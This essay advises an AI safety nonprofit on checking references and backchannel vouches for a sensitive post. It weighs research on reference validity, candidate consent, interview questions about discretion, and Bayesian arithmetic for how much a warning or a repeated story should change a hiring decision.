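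The best-known evidence on recommendation letters comes from university admissions. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined studies of letters for college and graduate school and found modest positive correlations with later success. Adding letters to test scores and earlier grades slightly improved predictions of who would finish a degree. Finishing a degree depends heavily on persistence, which teachers can observe but tests don't measure. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for references about character, though it is not direct evidence that references predict discretion.

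Peer ratings, in which people score colleagues they work beside, are perhaps the closest match to Tom's vouch. Schmidt and Hunter gave them a validity of .49, among the highest on their list. They also cite research in which removing the effect of friendship from the ratings left the validity unchanged, which would ease the worry that Tom is vouching for Ines simply because he likes her. But Sackett and colleagues traced the .49 to 31 studies and found that supervisors had commonly rated a trait such as industriousness or emotional adjustment rather than job performance. The figure may mostly reflect agreement between colleagues and bosses about someone's personality. Peer ratings also come from inside one organisation, where the rater is not helping a friend get a job elsewhere.

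### Why references are inflated and referees disagree

Candidates choose their own referees, which can make references much more favorable than their colleagues' opinions overall. Suppose a candidate has ten former colleagues whose opinions of her follow a bell curve, and she knows what each of them thinks. If she lists the three who like her work most, their average opinion will be about one standard deviation above the average for all ten. With twenty colleagues, the difference would be about one and a half standard deviations.

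Inflation distorts the ranking of candidates because it raises some scores more than others; a uniform increase would leave the order unchanged. A well-connected candidate can choose from many referees, while someone who has held one job under one difficult manager has no choice. Scores also bunch at the top of the scale, so "excellent" covers both the best person a referee ever worked with and someone who was merely pleasant.

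Referees have reasons to be kind. In a small field, a critical remark is quite likely to get back to the candidate, who may be a friend, a future colleague or a future reviewer of the referee's grant application. Walsh, Heighton and Dingens (2023), in *What should I say?*, tested whether the candidate's consent, confidentiality and legal protection for honest references would make referees less afraid and more willing to disclose that a candidate had been uncivil at work. The results were largely null. Confidentiality and legal protection seemed to affect disclosure in combination, but only at p < .10, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong up to one time in ten.

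Walsh and colleagues concluded that reference checks may be a limited tool for preventing incivility. Leaks may be different, since a referee might feel a duty to mention a leak but not rudeness. But the referee also has more to fear from making a serious accusation they cannot prove. The manager should not assume that promising Ines's supervisors confidentiality will get them to say whatever they are holding back.

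Even frank referees often disagree. Sackett and colleagues cite research that found an average correlation of about .52 between two raters' assessments of the same employee's performance, and .48 for complex jobs. Two referees who knew a candidate in different workplaces probably agree less than that, because they saw different behaviour. Ines's supervisors read her reports and Leila heard her at parties, so all three accounts may be accurate.

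Averaging several referees' opinions predicts better than relying on one, because referees make different mistakes. If a single referee has validity r and any two referees' opinions correlate at a, the average of k referees has validity r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a)). If r is .26 and a is .48, three referees reach .32, ten reach .36, and no number of them can pass .38. Most of the benefit comes from the first few calls. The formula also assumes that referees formed their opinions separately, so if three people repeat the same story about Ines, the manager has only one opinion.

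### Whether backchannel references are more accurate

Candidates don't choose their backchannel references, and many employers believe this makes the references more accurate. Roberto, Johnson and Reed (2018), in *The Use of 4th Party References in the Selection Process*, surveyed more than 300 people across a range of US industries. Over half had used an undisclosed backchannel source, which the paper calls a "fourth party". Respondents valued this information more than what listed references told them, and 57% called it extremely or very important in deciding whether to continue with a candidate or make an offer.

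These answers measure confidence, and Roberto and colleagues did not check whether the references were right. To check, a researcher would have to collect both kinds of reference for the same candidates, hire without looking at either, and later see which had predicted better. Without that comparison, the claimed advantage is based on practitioners' experience.

Employers learn little from experience about how well references predict performance and misconduct. An employer who hears a warning and rejects the candidate never finds out whether the warning was false. If the employer hires someone after a good report and all goes well, the employer credits the report, even though most hires would have gone well anyway.

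Some of the survey answers are also worrying. One respondent in five said it didn't matter how the source knew the applicant. Respondents said they were likely to ask a current coworker (85%), a friend (63%) or a member of their own family (55%). These sources are easy to trust, but they were chosen for their closeness to the employer and may hardly know the candidate. Roberto and colleagues list gossip, hidden agendas and accepting what trusted people say without question among the dangers.

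The better argument for backchannel references is that they can reach former colleagues whom the candidate left off the list, who probably include some who saw the candidate's faults. Leila is useful to the manager because she shared an office with Ines. Her friendship with the manager helps only in that it may make her more candid. If Leila had met Ines only twice, the same friendship would have made a weak impression sound like solid evidence.

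### When a voucher has reason to tell the truth

Saloner's *Old Boy Networks as Screening Mechanisms* (1985) models referees who want to place their own candidates but also need employers to keep believing them. That need gives referees a reason to be honest even when nobody can check a recommendation at the time, so their network can pass on useful information even though none of them is impartial.

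In a simplified model, Tom gains b from getting a friend hired, through her gratitude or the pleasure of her company. He thinks there is a chance p that she will turn out badly. If she does, the employer has a chance q of finding out, and Tom then loses credibility worth R to him. Looking only at his own interests, he should vouch for her when b is greater than p × q × R.

Let b be 2 and R be 10, in invented units. If Tom knows that his friend can't program, p is 1, and the employer will almost certainly notice, so q might be .9. He would expect to lose 9 by vouching and gain only 2, so he keeps quiet. If he knows that she leaks secrets, p is also 1, but the employer may never trace a leak, so q might be .05. He would then expect to lose only 0.5 by vouching. The threat to his reputation therefore gives him very little reason to be honest about her leaking, though it is enough to keep him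 honest about her programming.

The model leaves out conscience, and most people would not knowingly recommend a leaker to a laboratory that handles dangerous biology. But it helps explain why some vouches deserve more weight than others. A mentor who sends several people a year to the same employers has a large R, while a professor who will write to the nonprofit only once has almost none. This may partly explain why professors so often describe their students as brilliant.

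If R is very large, Tom will refuse to vouch for many good people, and an employer could easily mistake his caution for a warning. For example, if his credibility were worth 100 to him and q were .9, he would refuse to vouch for anyone with more than about a 2% chance of turning out badly.

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), Beaman and Magruder tested referral incentives in Kolkata. They paid people to do a task that required thought, then invited them to bring in someone they knew to do similar work. Some participants received a fixed fee for the referral, while for others part of the payment depended on the recruit's performance. The second group was less likely to bring relatives and more likely to bring coworkers. The incentive led to better recruits only among participants who had done well at the task themselves.

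So a recommender needs both a reason to choose well and the ability to judge. By analogy, a colleague who is careless with files may be a poor judge of whether Ines is careful with them, even if the vouch is sincere. The analogy is limited because the Kolkata researchers could measure a recruit's performance the same day, whereas no employer could measure how well Ines keeps secrets and pay Tom accordingly.

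### Theft, leaks and sabotage

All the validity figures above concern job performance. A spy may be an excellent engineer, and has good reason to be one, since promotion brings more access. An employer that wants to predict serious misconduct before hiring has much less evidence to rely on.

The largest body of relevant research concerns integrity tests, which are questionnaires designed to identify applicants likely to steal, sabotage equipment, fight or use drugs at work. Schmidt and Hunter report that the tests predict such behaviour and that they measure mostly conscientiousness, with some agreeableness and emotional stability. These are traits of people who follow rules in general. A committed activist who leaks on principle, or a spy, could score very well.

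It is uncertain how well the tests predict even ordinary performance. Sackett and colleagues compare two reviews, each covering about 7,000 applicants. One found a validity of .44 and the other .18. The earlier review drew on many unpublished studies from test publishers, and the later one had stricter rules for including studies, but specialists who examined both could not explain the gap. Sackett and colleagues settled on an average of .31. Because estimates differ this much for a common outcome, claims about predicting a rare one deserve caution, especially when they come from a company selling the test.

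References are harder still to study in this way because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose they predicted theft as well as they predict performance, at .26, and one hire in 200 steals. The thieves' references would average about three-quarters of a standard deviation below everyone else's. A researcher would need about 14 known thieves, and so about 2,800 hires, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For ordinary performance, about 115 hires would be enough.

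This assumes that the employer catches every thief. If it catches one in five, the researcher needs about 14,000 hires, and the uncaught thieves count as honest employees. AI safety fellowships will probably produce less than a fifth as many graduates in 2026, so the whole field would need many years to supply that many hires. Employers also turn away the candidates with the worst references, so the data leave out the people most likely to show that references work. Companies that discover a theft often have reasons to keep it quiet.

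A researcher could instead start from known spies and leakers and look for warning signs in their pasts, but this approach has no comparison group. If most of them had quarrelled with a manager, the researcher would still need to know how many loyal employees had done the same. Former colleagues also remember things differently after an arrest. And some people decide to betray an employer only after they are hired, because of debt, anger or an approach from outside, so even a perfect account of their past would not have revealed it.

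Carelessness is common enough to study. If one hire in ten shares something they should not, and references predict this with a correlation of .26, about 340 hires would be enough to detect the relationship. A few large employers could pool that many hires, but they would have to record small lapses consistently, and their staff would have to feel safe admitting such lapses.

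## Choosing referees, getting consent and asking the questions

Before calling anyone else about Ines, the manager should write down what she still needs to know. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring*, a 2005 guide for government managers, sensibly limits reference calls to topics that bear on the job, that earlier stages have left open, and that people who worked with the candidate would know about. If a work test has already shown that Ines can design a biology evaluation, asking referees about that would take time away from asking how she handles confidential results, which no test has shown.

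The US Department of Justice treats skill and trustworthiness as separate subjects. Its officials check references to learn about past performance. For lawyers it also requires "vouchering", which uses a form with standard questions about honesty, reliability and loyalty. *Reference Checking in the Department of Justice* (2013), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, found that only 15 of 88 hiring officials could correctly explain the difference, and that some offices used the vouchering form in place of a reference check. AI safety employers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and neglect trustworthiness, because the endorsements that MATS describes are mostly about skill. The manager can guard against this by listing her questions under two headings, skill and trustworthiness.

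She should also decide now what findings would rule Ines out, and hold the other finalists to the same standard, because being fair is much harder after hearing a vivid story. The Board recommends that the future supervisor make the calls and that nobody with a personal stake in a candidate do so, which excludes Tom. The manager may have a stake of her own if she has been searching for months and badly wants to stop. She could ask a colleague who has not met Ines to read her notes.

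### Telling the candidate

The manager should then tell Ines what checks to expect. A short message is enough, and in it the manager could explain that the nonprofit will speak to three people Ines names and perhaps to others who have worked with her, that it will ask about her work and how she handles confidential material, and that she can name anyone it should not contact. The message should also include a promise not to contact her current employer unless she agrees.

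That last promise matters most because a current employer who learns of the application might pass the applicant over for promotion or dismiss them. Acas' *When an employer must give a reference*, guidance from the UK's public advisory body on employment, tells recruiters to make a conditional offer and get the applicant's permission before approaching a current employer. NHS Employers, which sets hiring standards for the health service, requires permission in all cases. In AI safety, the manager should probably extend the rule to anyone likely to tell the current employer, such as a board member or a housemate who works there. If Ines refuses, someone who recently left her team is a good substitute, and the manager should not hold the refusal against her.

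An early warning also gives Ines time to raise problems herself. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes how the Toronto consultant Doren Barak asks candidates what their managers would say about them, including the bad parts, and then asks the managers to elaborate on the weaknesses the candidates mentioned. Barak finds that referees discuss faults quite openly when the candidate has revealed them first. If Ines says that she used to talk too freely about results and has stopped, her supervisors can confirm or dispute this without feeling they have betrayed her.

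Guides disagree about when to call referees. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board prefers to call when a handful of finalists remain, so that the calls can affect the choice between them. Kaplan-Moss, in *How to Check References*, waits until he has decided to make an offer, partly because every call risks exposing someone's job search. For a sensitive post, it seems reasonable for the manager to call listed referees for two or three finalists, but wait until she has made a conditional offer before calling anyone the candidate didn't name.

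### Whether to contact people the candidate did not name

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, argues for going beyond the candidate's list of referees. Many people in AI safety belong to the EA movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The writer has hired staff and assessed grants in EA for over ten years, and likes to get a broad range of references, ideally from people who have worked with both the writer and the applicant. The writer has seen how good these referees are at the skill in question and knows how effusive they usually are, so can better judge what their praise means. If the manager knows that Tom calls half his colleagues brilliant, she can discount the word, but she can't do that for a stranger.

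The post also suggests why trades differ so much in how they use references. A large company can cope with one mediocre hire, but a start-up might fail because of one. In a small profession, referees have a reason to be candid because they want to keep their credibility with employers. A small AI safety nonprofit is like the start-up, and it hires from a small profession. But its referees also expect to meet the candidate again, which gives them a reason to hold back criticism.

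Another EA Forum post, *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA*, is more dismissive of references the subject has picked. Its writer prefers to ask trusted mutual acquaintances who worked directly with the person, ideally while things were going badly. The writer has twice kept a distance from someone because of small signals picked up this way, though these two cases don't show whether the signals were right. The writer admits that having good alternatives made it easy to stay away.

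The best objection comes from a commenter on the first post who also hires people. The commenter agrees that informal references are very useful, but thinks they can be really biasing and worries that they are becoming more common. The commenter now turns down most requests and usually asks the hiring manager to get the candidate's consent. One reason is that a dismissed employee and their former employer may be legally bound by an agreement not to disparage each other. A referee who declines because of such an agreement cannot explain why, and the new employer may take the silence as a bad sign. The commenter also feels that answering often breaks the candidate's trust, because the candidate would object if they knew. Some hiring managers had even asked about people who reported to the commenter at the time. Those people had already mentioned that they were looking for work, but if they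 hadn't, the request would have revealed it.

Many employers don't ask for consent. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General surveyed 88 officials, and 59 said they were likely to call someone they knew personally at the applicant's current or former workplace. In answer to another question, 56 said they at least sometimes asked referees for further names, and only 15 of them got the applicant's permission first. In *42% of job references are secret*, Snyder reports receiving 48 calls over twelve months about former staff of Textio, the software company she used to run. Candidates had not requested 20 of those calls.

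Snyder's experience is also a good argument for backchannel references. She has given an explicitly negative reference only twice, both times because the candidate had behaved unethically at work, and both times to an employer who contacted her without the candidate's knowledge. She agrees to be a listed reference only when her feedback is positive on balance, so an employer who relied on listed references would not have heard about either case from her.

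This is a reason to contact unlisted people, but not a reason to do it secretly. Snyder herself thinks employers who make such calls should tell candidates at the start. Most of the commenter's objections also disappear once the candidate consents. A candidate who knows about the call can also explain that an agreement prevents a former manager from speaking. However, the candidate may coach the referee or refuse permission. Referees may also be more guarded, although the candidate's consent made little difference to what they disclosed in the workplace incivility experiment described earlier.

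OPM and SHRM differ on how specific the consent should be. OPM suggests asking the candidate about each new person whom a referee recommends. SHRM considers general permission enough, provided the employer respects any exclusions and doesn't contact the current employer. General permission seems adequate for former colleagues, but the manager should get the candidate's specific consent before contacting anyone who might reveal the job search. Ines may have a good reason to exclude someone, such as a supervisor who harassed her. The manager can then ask for another person who saw the same work, which would supply most of the missing information without making Ines recount a painful experience.

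Employers should not make a backchannel reference a condition of hiring. Kaplan-Moss points out in *Yes, You Should Check References* that an employer who did so would hire only from its own circle. He uses these references early, as a rough screen, and interviews the candidates with enthusiastic references first. For AI safety, screening this way seems a mistake because it gives a further advantage to candidates who already have connections. Snyder's advice to make these calls at the very end is better.

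### Letting the employer choose and the candidate arrange

*Hiring*, an undated guide for company managers, proposes a way to get most of the benefit of backchannel references without hiding them from the candidate. In a second interview, the employer goes through the candidate's whole career and writes down the name of the direct manager in each job, adding peers if needed to reach at least seven names. After making a verbal offer that depends on the references, the employer picks three to seven people from the list, and the candidate asks them to talk to the employer.

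With this method, the employer chooses the referees, which weakens the usual bias toward people who admire the candidate. The referees have also all worked directly with the candidate, which *Hiring* argues is rarely true of backchannel contacts. *Hiring* calls the method proven but offers no data. It also treats a former manager's unwillingness to talk for ten minutes as a warning sign, which is too harsh because some companies forbid references and some managers bear grudges. People early in their careers may struggle to name seven colleagues.

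This is probably the best default for sensitive posts. The manager can ask Ines who gave her confidential material in each job, and choose referees from those people. The manager would need a disclosed backchannel reference only if none of them could speak about something important. She has already contacted Leila without permission, so she should tell Ines that she asked someone not on the list, and let Ines respond to what she heard.

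### Picking people who would know

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board suggests that a referee should have worked with the candidate for at least six months in the past five years. Of the people discussed in Snyder's calls, 39% had last worked with her more than five years earlier, so she would not have met this standard for them. The Board prefers supervisors, who have usually had to assess the candidate formally, but recommends adding peers and people the candidate has managed. Peers may be better placed than supervisors to judge a candidate's discretion, since most people are careful in front of the boss.

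Three referees are a reasonable start. If their accounts conflict on something that matters, the manager should call more people. Like a clearance investigator, she can ask each referee who else worked closely with Ines.

An employer can also calibrate its referees over time by keeping their exact words and noting, a year or two later, how each hire turned out. After several hires, the manager may find that one professor's "solid" means excellent and another's means dull. Comparisons help with a referee she doesn't know. If a supervisor says Ines is the most careful of the twelve researchers he has managed, the manager learns more than if he had called her "very careful". Calibration works much less well for discretion than for skill, because employers rarely discover leaks.

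### A question set for discretion and integrity

The manager should ask every referee the same core questions and follow up as the answers require. She should start with factual questions, which are easy to answer, and leave the awkward subjects until the referee has relaxed. The questions below fit a call of about 20 minutes.

| Subject | Question | What makes the answer usable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | How did you work together, and when? | Dates, shared tasks and how often they met |
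| Confidential material | What sort of confidential material did you see her handle, and what did she do with it? | A real occasion, and how the referee knows |
| Pressure | Did anyone who wasn't entitled to it ask her about it? | What she told them |
| Mistakes | Tell me about a mistake she made with information or access. How did you find out? | Whether she reported it, how quickly, and what she changed |
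| Disagreement | When she disagreed with a decision to keep something confidential, what did she do? | Whom she told, and whether she kept it confidential meanwhile |
| Same access | If you were responsible for that material now, would you give her the same access? | Yes or no, with a reason and any limits |
| Anything else | What should I have asked? | Time to think before answering |

The second half of the question about mistakes is important because almost everyone who handles sensitive files eventually sends one to the wrong place, and an employer can contain the damage if it hears quickly. "She told me within the hour" is a better answer than "I can't think of any", which may just mean that the referee never looked. The question about access is a narrower version of the one Kaplan-Moss considers most important, which is whether the referee would hire or work with the person again. The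 narrower version is better here because people happily work with likeable colleagues they would not trust with a password.

The referee can answer all of these questions without revealing the confidential material. If a referee starts describing it anyway, the manager should stop them and perhaps give less weight to their opinion of other people's discretion.

Many employers avoid asking directly about bad conduct. In a survey by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 55 of the 88 officials did not ask outright whether an applicant had performed or behaved poorly, often because they were unsure whether they could. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board advises them to ask. Kaplan-Moss finds that referees resist naming a weakness but will say what the person needed to improve and whether the person improved. Asking about improvement would be a suitable way to raise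 carelessness, since people can correct it.

### Turning a vague answer into a usable one

Suppose one of Ines's supervisors says, "She's completely trustworthy." The manager can't use this yet, so she asks what he has seen that makes him say so. He replies that Ines was always professional. The manager then asks whether Ines ever held something that other people wanted to see. He remembers that Ines had the results of a model test for six weeks before publication, and that a friend at the company that made the model asked her how the model had done. Ines referred the friend to him and told him about the request the same day.

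The manager now knows about a specific time Ines was tempted and how she responded. The supervisor heard about it from Ines, so it is weaker evidence than if the friend had complained to him that she wouldn't talk. The manager can ask the supervisor whether he ever heard from the friend.

Vague criticism needs the same treatment. If a referee says that Ines "could be a bit loose", the manager should ask for an example and wait. She should not suggest one, because asking "You mean at parties?" would give the referee Leila's story, and the referee might repeat it as if confirming it. If the referee has no example, the manager should write that down.

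Both Kaplan-Moss and the Board tell callers to notice hesitation. The Board also tells them to listen for tremors in the voice, but warns that some people simply speak slowly and recommends learning a referee's normal rhythm during the easy questions. A pause is a good reason to ask another question, but the manager shouldn't record it as a finding, because the referee may be nervous for an unrelated reason, such as their boss walking past.

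### Recording and comparing

The manager should use the same form for every call and record the date, the questions and the referee's words as exactly as she can. She should keep her own impressions in a separate column. For each claim, she needs to mark whether the referee saw the event, heard about it from Ines or heard about it from someone else.

Informal calls often leave no record. A third of the Justice Department officials who were likely to call personal contacts regarded those conversations as off the record. If the employer rejects someone because of an unrecorded remark, nobody can check what the contact said or whether the manager misunderstood it. The manager can agree to keep a referee's name from the candidate where the law allows, but she should still write down what the referee said.

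Then she compares the accounts with each other, with the interview and with the work test. Small differences are normal, since people remember different things. The Board suggests that a lack of minor discrepancies may be a sign of coaching. If a larger difference remains, OPM suggests giving the candidate a chance to clarify it. For instance, Ines might explain that the results Leila heard about had appeared online the week before.

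### Friends, partners, rivals and funders

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow* argues that employers should hear from people with a conflict of interest, because the people who know most about a candidate usually have some stake in the outcome. It recommends finding out how serious the conflict is and giving the information less weight accordingly. Some employers refuse to hear from such people at all. One organisation barred departing staff from helping to choose their replacements, in case they favoured people like themselves, and so lost the advice of the people who best knew the jobs.

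The manager can ask every referee whether anything in their relationship with Ines, or with the nonprofit, might affect what they say. She should then consider whether any conflict would bias the referee for or against Ines, and give more weight to statements that go against that bias, such as a friend's reluctant account of a leak or a rival's praise. Conflicts also affect opinions more than they affect details that someone else can confirm, so the manager should rely on a conflicted referee mainly for events, dates and names of witnesses.

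A friend who has worked with Ines can be a good referee if the questions are thorough. A romantic partner is a poor referee, even if the two shared an office, because the partner may lose income or have to move depending on the result. Asking the partner what Ines reveals at home would also intrude badly on both of them.

Rivals are common in a field where groups compete for the same grants and staff. A current employer may also be a rival, and may be tempted to criticise someone it wants to keep or praise someone it wants to lose. Funders are harder to judge, because a funder who gave Ines a grant has some interest in her success and may have seen only her reports. If the same funder supports the nonprofit, the manager may also feel unable to ignore its opinion. It would help if a colleague who doesn't handle that relationship assessed what the funder said.

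### Advice for referees

A referee should begin with how they know the candidate, for how long, and when they last worked together. Then they should describe what they saw, without going beyond what they know. Leila could have written something much fairer than what she sent, in four sentences. She could have told the manager that she shared an office with Ines for eight months, never worked on a project with her, and twice heard her describe unpublished results at a party. She could have added that she did not know whether the results were confidential.

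A referee who passes on something they heard from others should say at the time that it is second-hand, and whether the person who told them had seen it. The researcher who warned the nonprofit's staff at the conference had only a second-hand story and gave no details. It would have been better to ask the original source to speak to the nonprofit directly. Where that's impossible, the referee should consider leaving the story out, since the listener will probably remember the accusation and forget that it was second-hand.

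Referees are often right to decline. Snyder declined to give feedback in 11 of her 48 calls, mostly because she didn't know enough to judge whether the person could do the job. Referees should also decline if a contract forbids them to answer, if the candidate has not agreed to the call, or if the question concerns health, religion or another private matter. When a candidate asks Snyder for a reference and hers would be negative on balance, she suggests they ask someone else, which is kinder than agreeing and then criticising them.

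Employers read meaning into refusals. The Board describes hiring officials who ask whether a refusal means the referee has nothing positive to say. A referee can protect candidates from this by following a fixed rule, such as never answering without the candidate's permission, and stating it each time. The rule also has to cover people the referee would love to praise. If Leila makes exceptions for her favourite colleagues, employers will take her silence about anyone else as a bad reference.

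Referees in this field should also check who is calling. The Board recommends taking the caller's name and calling back on the organisation's main number, mainly to catch services that candidates hire to test their referees. The same precaution would stop a stranger from posing as a recruiter to learn which researchers have access to model weights.

### Standard evaluations from mentors

The Board advises referees not to write letters, partly because candidates often draft them and partly because employers can't ask a letter questions. MATS Research wants mentors to write structured evaluations for departing fellows, which might avoid the first problem. MATS thinks these evaluations could dramatically reduce employers' uncertainty.

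With this format, mentors would write while their memories were fresh and before they knew which job the fellow wanted. Employers could compare fellows on the same scale, and a fellow without friends in the field would have something to show them. The format could also reduce the number of private calls about each graduate.

Asking mentors to evaluate their fellows would not by itself produce candid answers. Mentors like their fellows, and programmes want to place their graduates, so scores would drift upwards. A programme could show employers all the scores a mentor has given past fellows, so they would know whether a 9 was rare, but this works only for mentors who have supervised quite a few people. Fellows should be able to read the evaluation and add a reply, since it might follow them for years, though some mentors would then be more guarded.

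An evaluation for sensitive work also needs an entry on confidentiality, which MATS's list lacks. The entry should say what confidential material the fellow handled and what the mentor saw them do with it. If the fellow handled none, the entry should read "not observed", and employers should not treat this as a low score, because many good fellows work only on published models. A mentor who felt obliged to score them anyway would be guessing.

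Some of the organisations MATS interviewed would rather assess candidates directly, in four-week work trials that could screen four or five times as many people as longer fellowships. A month of real work may show a lot about a candidate's skill but less about their discretion, because people have good reason to be discreet while they are being assessed. Former colleagues who saw the candidate when nothing was at stake would still know more about how discreet they usually are.

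### What candidates can ask about employers

Candidates take a risk too, and *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* encourages them to ask about the people they would work with, especially the manager. Former staff can usually speak more freely than current staff. A reader's reply to the post advises prospective doctoral students to contact a supervisor's recent graduates, who know how the experience turned out. *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA* gives the same advice about partners and funders. It warns that some well-meaning people take on too much and keep others waiting for months, and it suggests asking funders for concrete commitments early.

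Ines could ask a former employee of the nonprofit what happened when someone admitted mishandling a file. If the director shouted at that person, the staff have probably learned to hide their mistakes, and Ines would be working with dangerous material alongside them. She could also ask how the nonprofit dealt with disagreements over publication, and whether it kept job applications private.

A candidate checking on a nonprofit should follow the same rules she would want it to follow when checking on her. She should directly ask people who worked there, separate what they saw from what they heard, and give the manager a chance to answer anything serious. This is generally safer after she receives an offer, when the employer has committed itself and a clumsy question is less likely to lose her the job. If she has no contacts at the nonprofit, she can ask the manager for the names of two people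 who have left.

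## Calculating what vouches and warnings add

After her calls, the manager must decide how much each thing she heard should change her opinion of Ines. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, if she can estimate two quantities. The base rate is how common a problem is among all candidates. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a piece of evidence, such as a warning, turns up for candidates with the problem as for those without it.

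The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For example, a risk of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

To turn odds of a to b back into a probability, divide a by a + b.

The inputs in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI safety jobs. Of 1,000 candidates for a sensitive post, 5 would commit a serious breach, such as stealing model weights. An employer who asks around hears a warning about 40% of those 5 and about 5% of the other 995. The likelihood ratio is 40%/5%, or 8. The odds of a breach start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, and a warning raises them to 8 to 199. A warned candidate's risk is therefore 8/207, or about 4%.

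Counting people gives the same answer. The employer hears warnings about 2 of the 5 and roughly 50 of the 995, so roughly 52 candidates have a warning against them, and 2 of them deserve it.

Hearing nothing bad changes the risk even less. If 60% of the people who would commit a breach and 95% of the others get a clean check, the likelihood ratio is about 0.63, and a clean check lowers the risk from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Three of the five people who would commit a breach still pass. If a clean check led the nonprofit to relax access controls that would have halved the loss from a breach, it would be worse off than if it had kept the controls and never called anyone.

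### Rare breaches and common faults

Suppose one candidate in ten shows some kind of poor conduct, such as talking loosely about confidential results, and a warning about it is just as accurate as before. The warning raises the odds that a candidate has this fault from 1:9 to 8:9, a risk of about 47%, whereas an equally accurate warning about theft still leaves theft very unlikely. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 have the fault and 40 of those attract a warning, as do 45 of the other 900.

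Government screening has the same difficulty. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council for the US government, describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies, and a lie detector more accurate than any real one. If the test's threshold is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If the threshold is raised so that only 39 loyal employees fail, the test misses 8 of the 10 spies. An employer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to count any expression of unease as a warning or only a detailed account from a witness.

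The committee found that the base rate mattered far more than the accuracy of the test or how strictly examiners set it. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a test catches half of all liars. If it is given to criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying, but if only one person in 1,000 is lying, that share falls to 0.4%. The committee also thought unauthorised disclosure, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage.

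The manager should therefore work out what a warning is about before weighing it. Leila's remark concerns loose talk, so the 10% calculation applies. The researcher at the conference only suggested being a bit careful around Ines, which could refer to loose talk or spying, though spying is probably the less likely meaning.

### When a warning should decide the matter

A risk of 4% is too high for some jobs and acceptable for others. Let p be the chance that the candidate will commit a breach. Hiring the candidate loses p × harm on average. Rejecting the candidate loses (1 − p) × cost, where the cost is what the employer gives up by turning away a good hire. The employer should reject the candidate when

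p × harm > (1 − p) × cost

which is the same as p > cost / (harm + cost).

With a harm of 100 and a cost of 5, in invented units, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Raising the harm to 200 lowers the threshold to 5/205, or about 2.4%. The warned candidate's risk of about 4% falls between the two, so on the same evidence the employer should hire this person for the less dangerous job and reject them for the more dangerous one.

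Rejecting all 52 warned candidates prevents two breaches but turns away about 50 good hires, a loss of about 250. Preventing the breaches avoids a loss of 200 in the less dangerous job and 400 in the other, so rejecting everyone with a warning is worthwhile only in the more dangerous job.

The loss from turning away a good candidate also varies. If the runner-up is nearly as good, the loss might be 1, which lowers the threshold for the less dangerous job to about 1%. The warning is then enough to change the decision for that job too. Tighter controls that cut the harm from 200 to 20 would raise the threshold to 20%, and a single warning would no longer be nearly enough to reach it.

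The formula counts only the employer's losses, although 50 harmless people also lose a job. An employer that gave their loss the same weight as its own would count the loss from rejecting a harmless candidate as 10 instead of 5. The threshold for the more dangerous job would then rise to about 4.8%, so the employer would hire the warned candidate for it.

Employers can also work out when a check can't change their decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for medical tests, one for when a doctor should test and another for when the doctor should treat without testing. In the less dangerous job, a candidate stays below the rejection threshold even after a warning if the base rate is under about 0.6%, and exceeds it even after a clean check if the base rate is over about 7%. The assumed base rate is 0.5%, so no result of this check would change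 the decision. In the more dangerous job, the check can change the decision at base rates between about 0.3% and 3.8%.

This assumes that the employer must hire or reject as soon as it hears the warning. The National Research Council advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, and an employer can treat a warning the same way.

### One story heard twice

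If a second warning is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, from 8:199 to 64:199, and the risk rises from 4% to about 24%. The warnings are independent if, among equally trustworthy candidates, those who attract one are no more likely than the rest to attract the other. If the second speaker is only repeating the first one's story, the risk stays at 4%.

Often the manager can't tell which of these has happened. Suppose that half of all warnings, true or false, are repeated to the employer by someone who has heard the story, and that otherwise the second speaker makes up their own mind. Then 28% of the candidates who would commit a breach receive two warnings, as do about 2.6% of the others, and a candidate with two warnings has only about a 5% risk of committing a breach. Even if people repeat just one warning in ten, the risk is about 11%. Independent false warnings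 rarely coincide, so a little gossip can account for most of the innocent people who receive two.

People are bad at making this correction. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Everyone read one pessimistic article, plus either one optimistic article, four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, or four optimistic articles that all cited the same expert. Compared with people who read one optimistic article, those who read four experts were 15 points more confident of growth on a 100-point scale, and those who read the same expert four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference was not statistically significant.

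Most participants could identify the experts they had read about, so poor memory does not explain the result. Asking them about the sources before they gave their ratings did not help either. But Yousif and colleagues found that people did discount repetition of information that a person could perceive directly, such as an event they witnessed. This is another reason for the manager to ask each referee what they saw themselves.

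In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, people's confidence rose about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising only for those who saw different experts. An employer seldom hears more than three or four accounts of a candidate, so may give accounts that all come from one source as much weight as independent ones.

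Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a model in which everyone assumes that the people before them judged independently. The earliest opinions get far too much weight, and later people become very confident even when they are wrong. In a small field, the first person to tell a story about a candidate could have the same influence.

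A cautious employer could ignore the second warning. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. It proves that when there are two possible truths and two possible actions, relying on a single source can give the best guaranteed result. Hiring fits fairly well, since the candidate is safe or unsafe and the employer hires or rejects. But the guarantee protects against the worst possible relationship between the sources, and the employer can often learn the real one by asking each source where they got the story.

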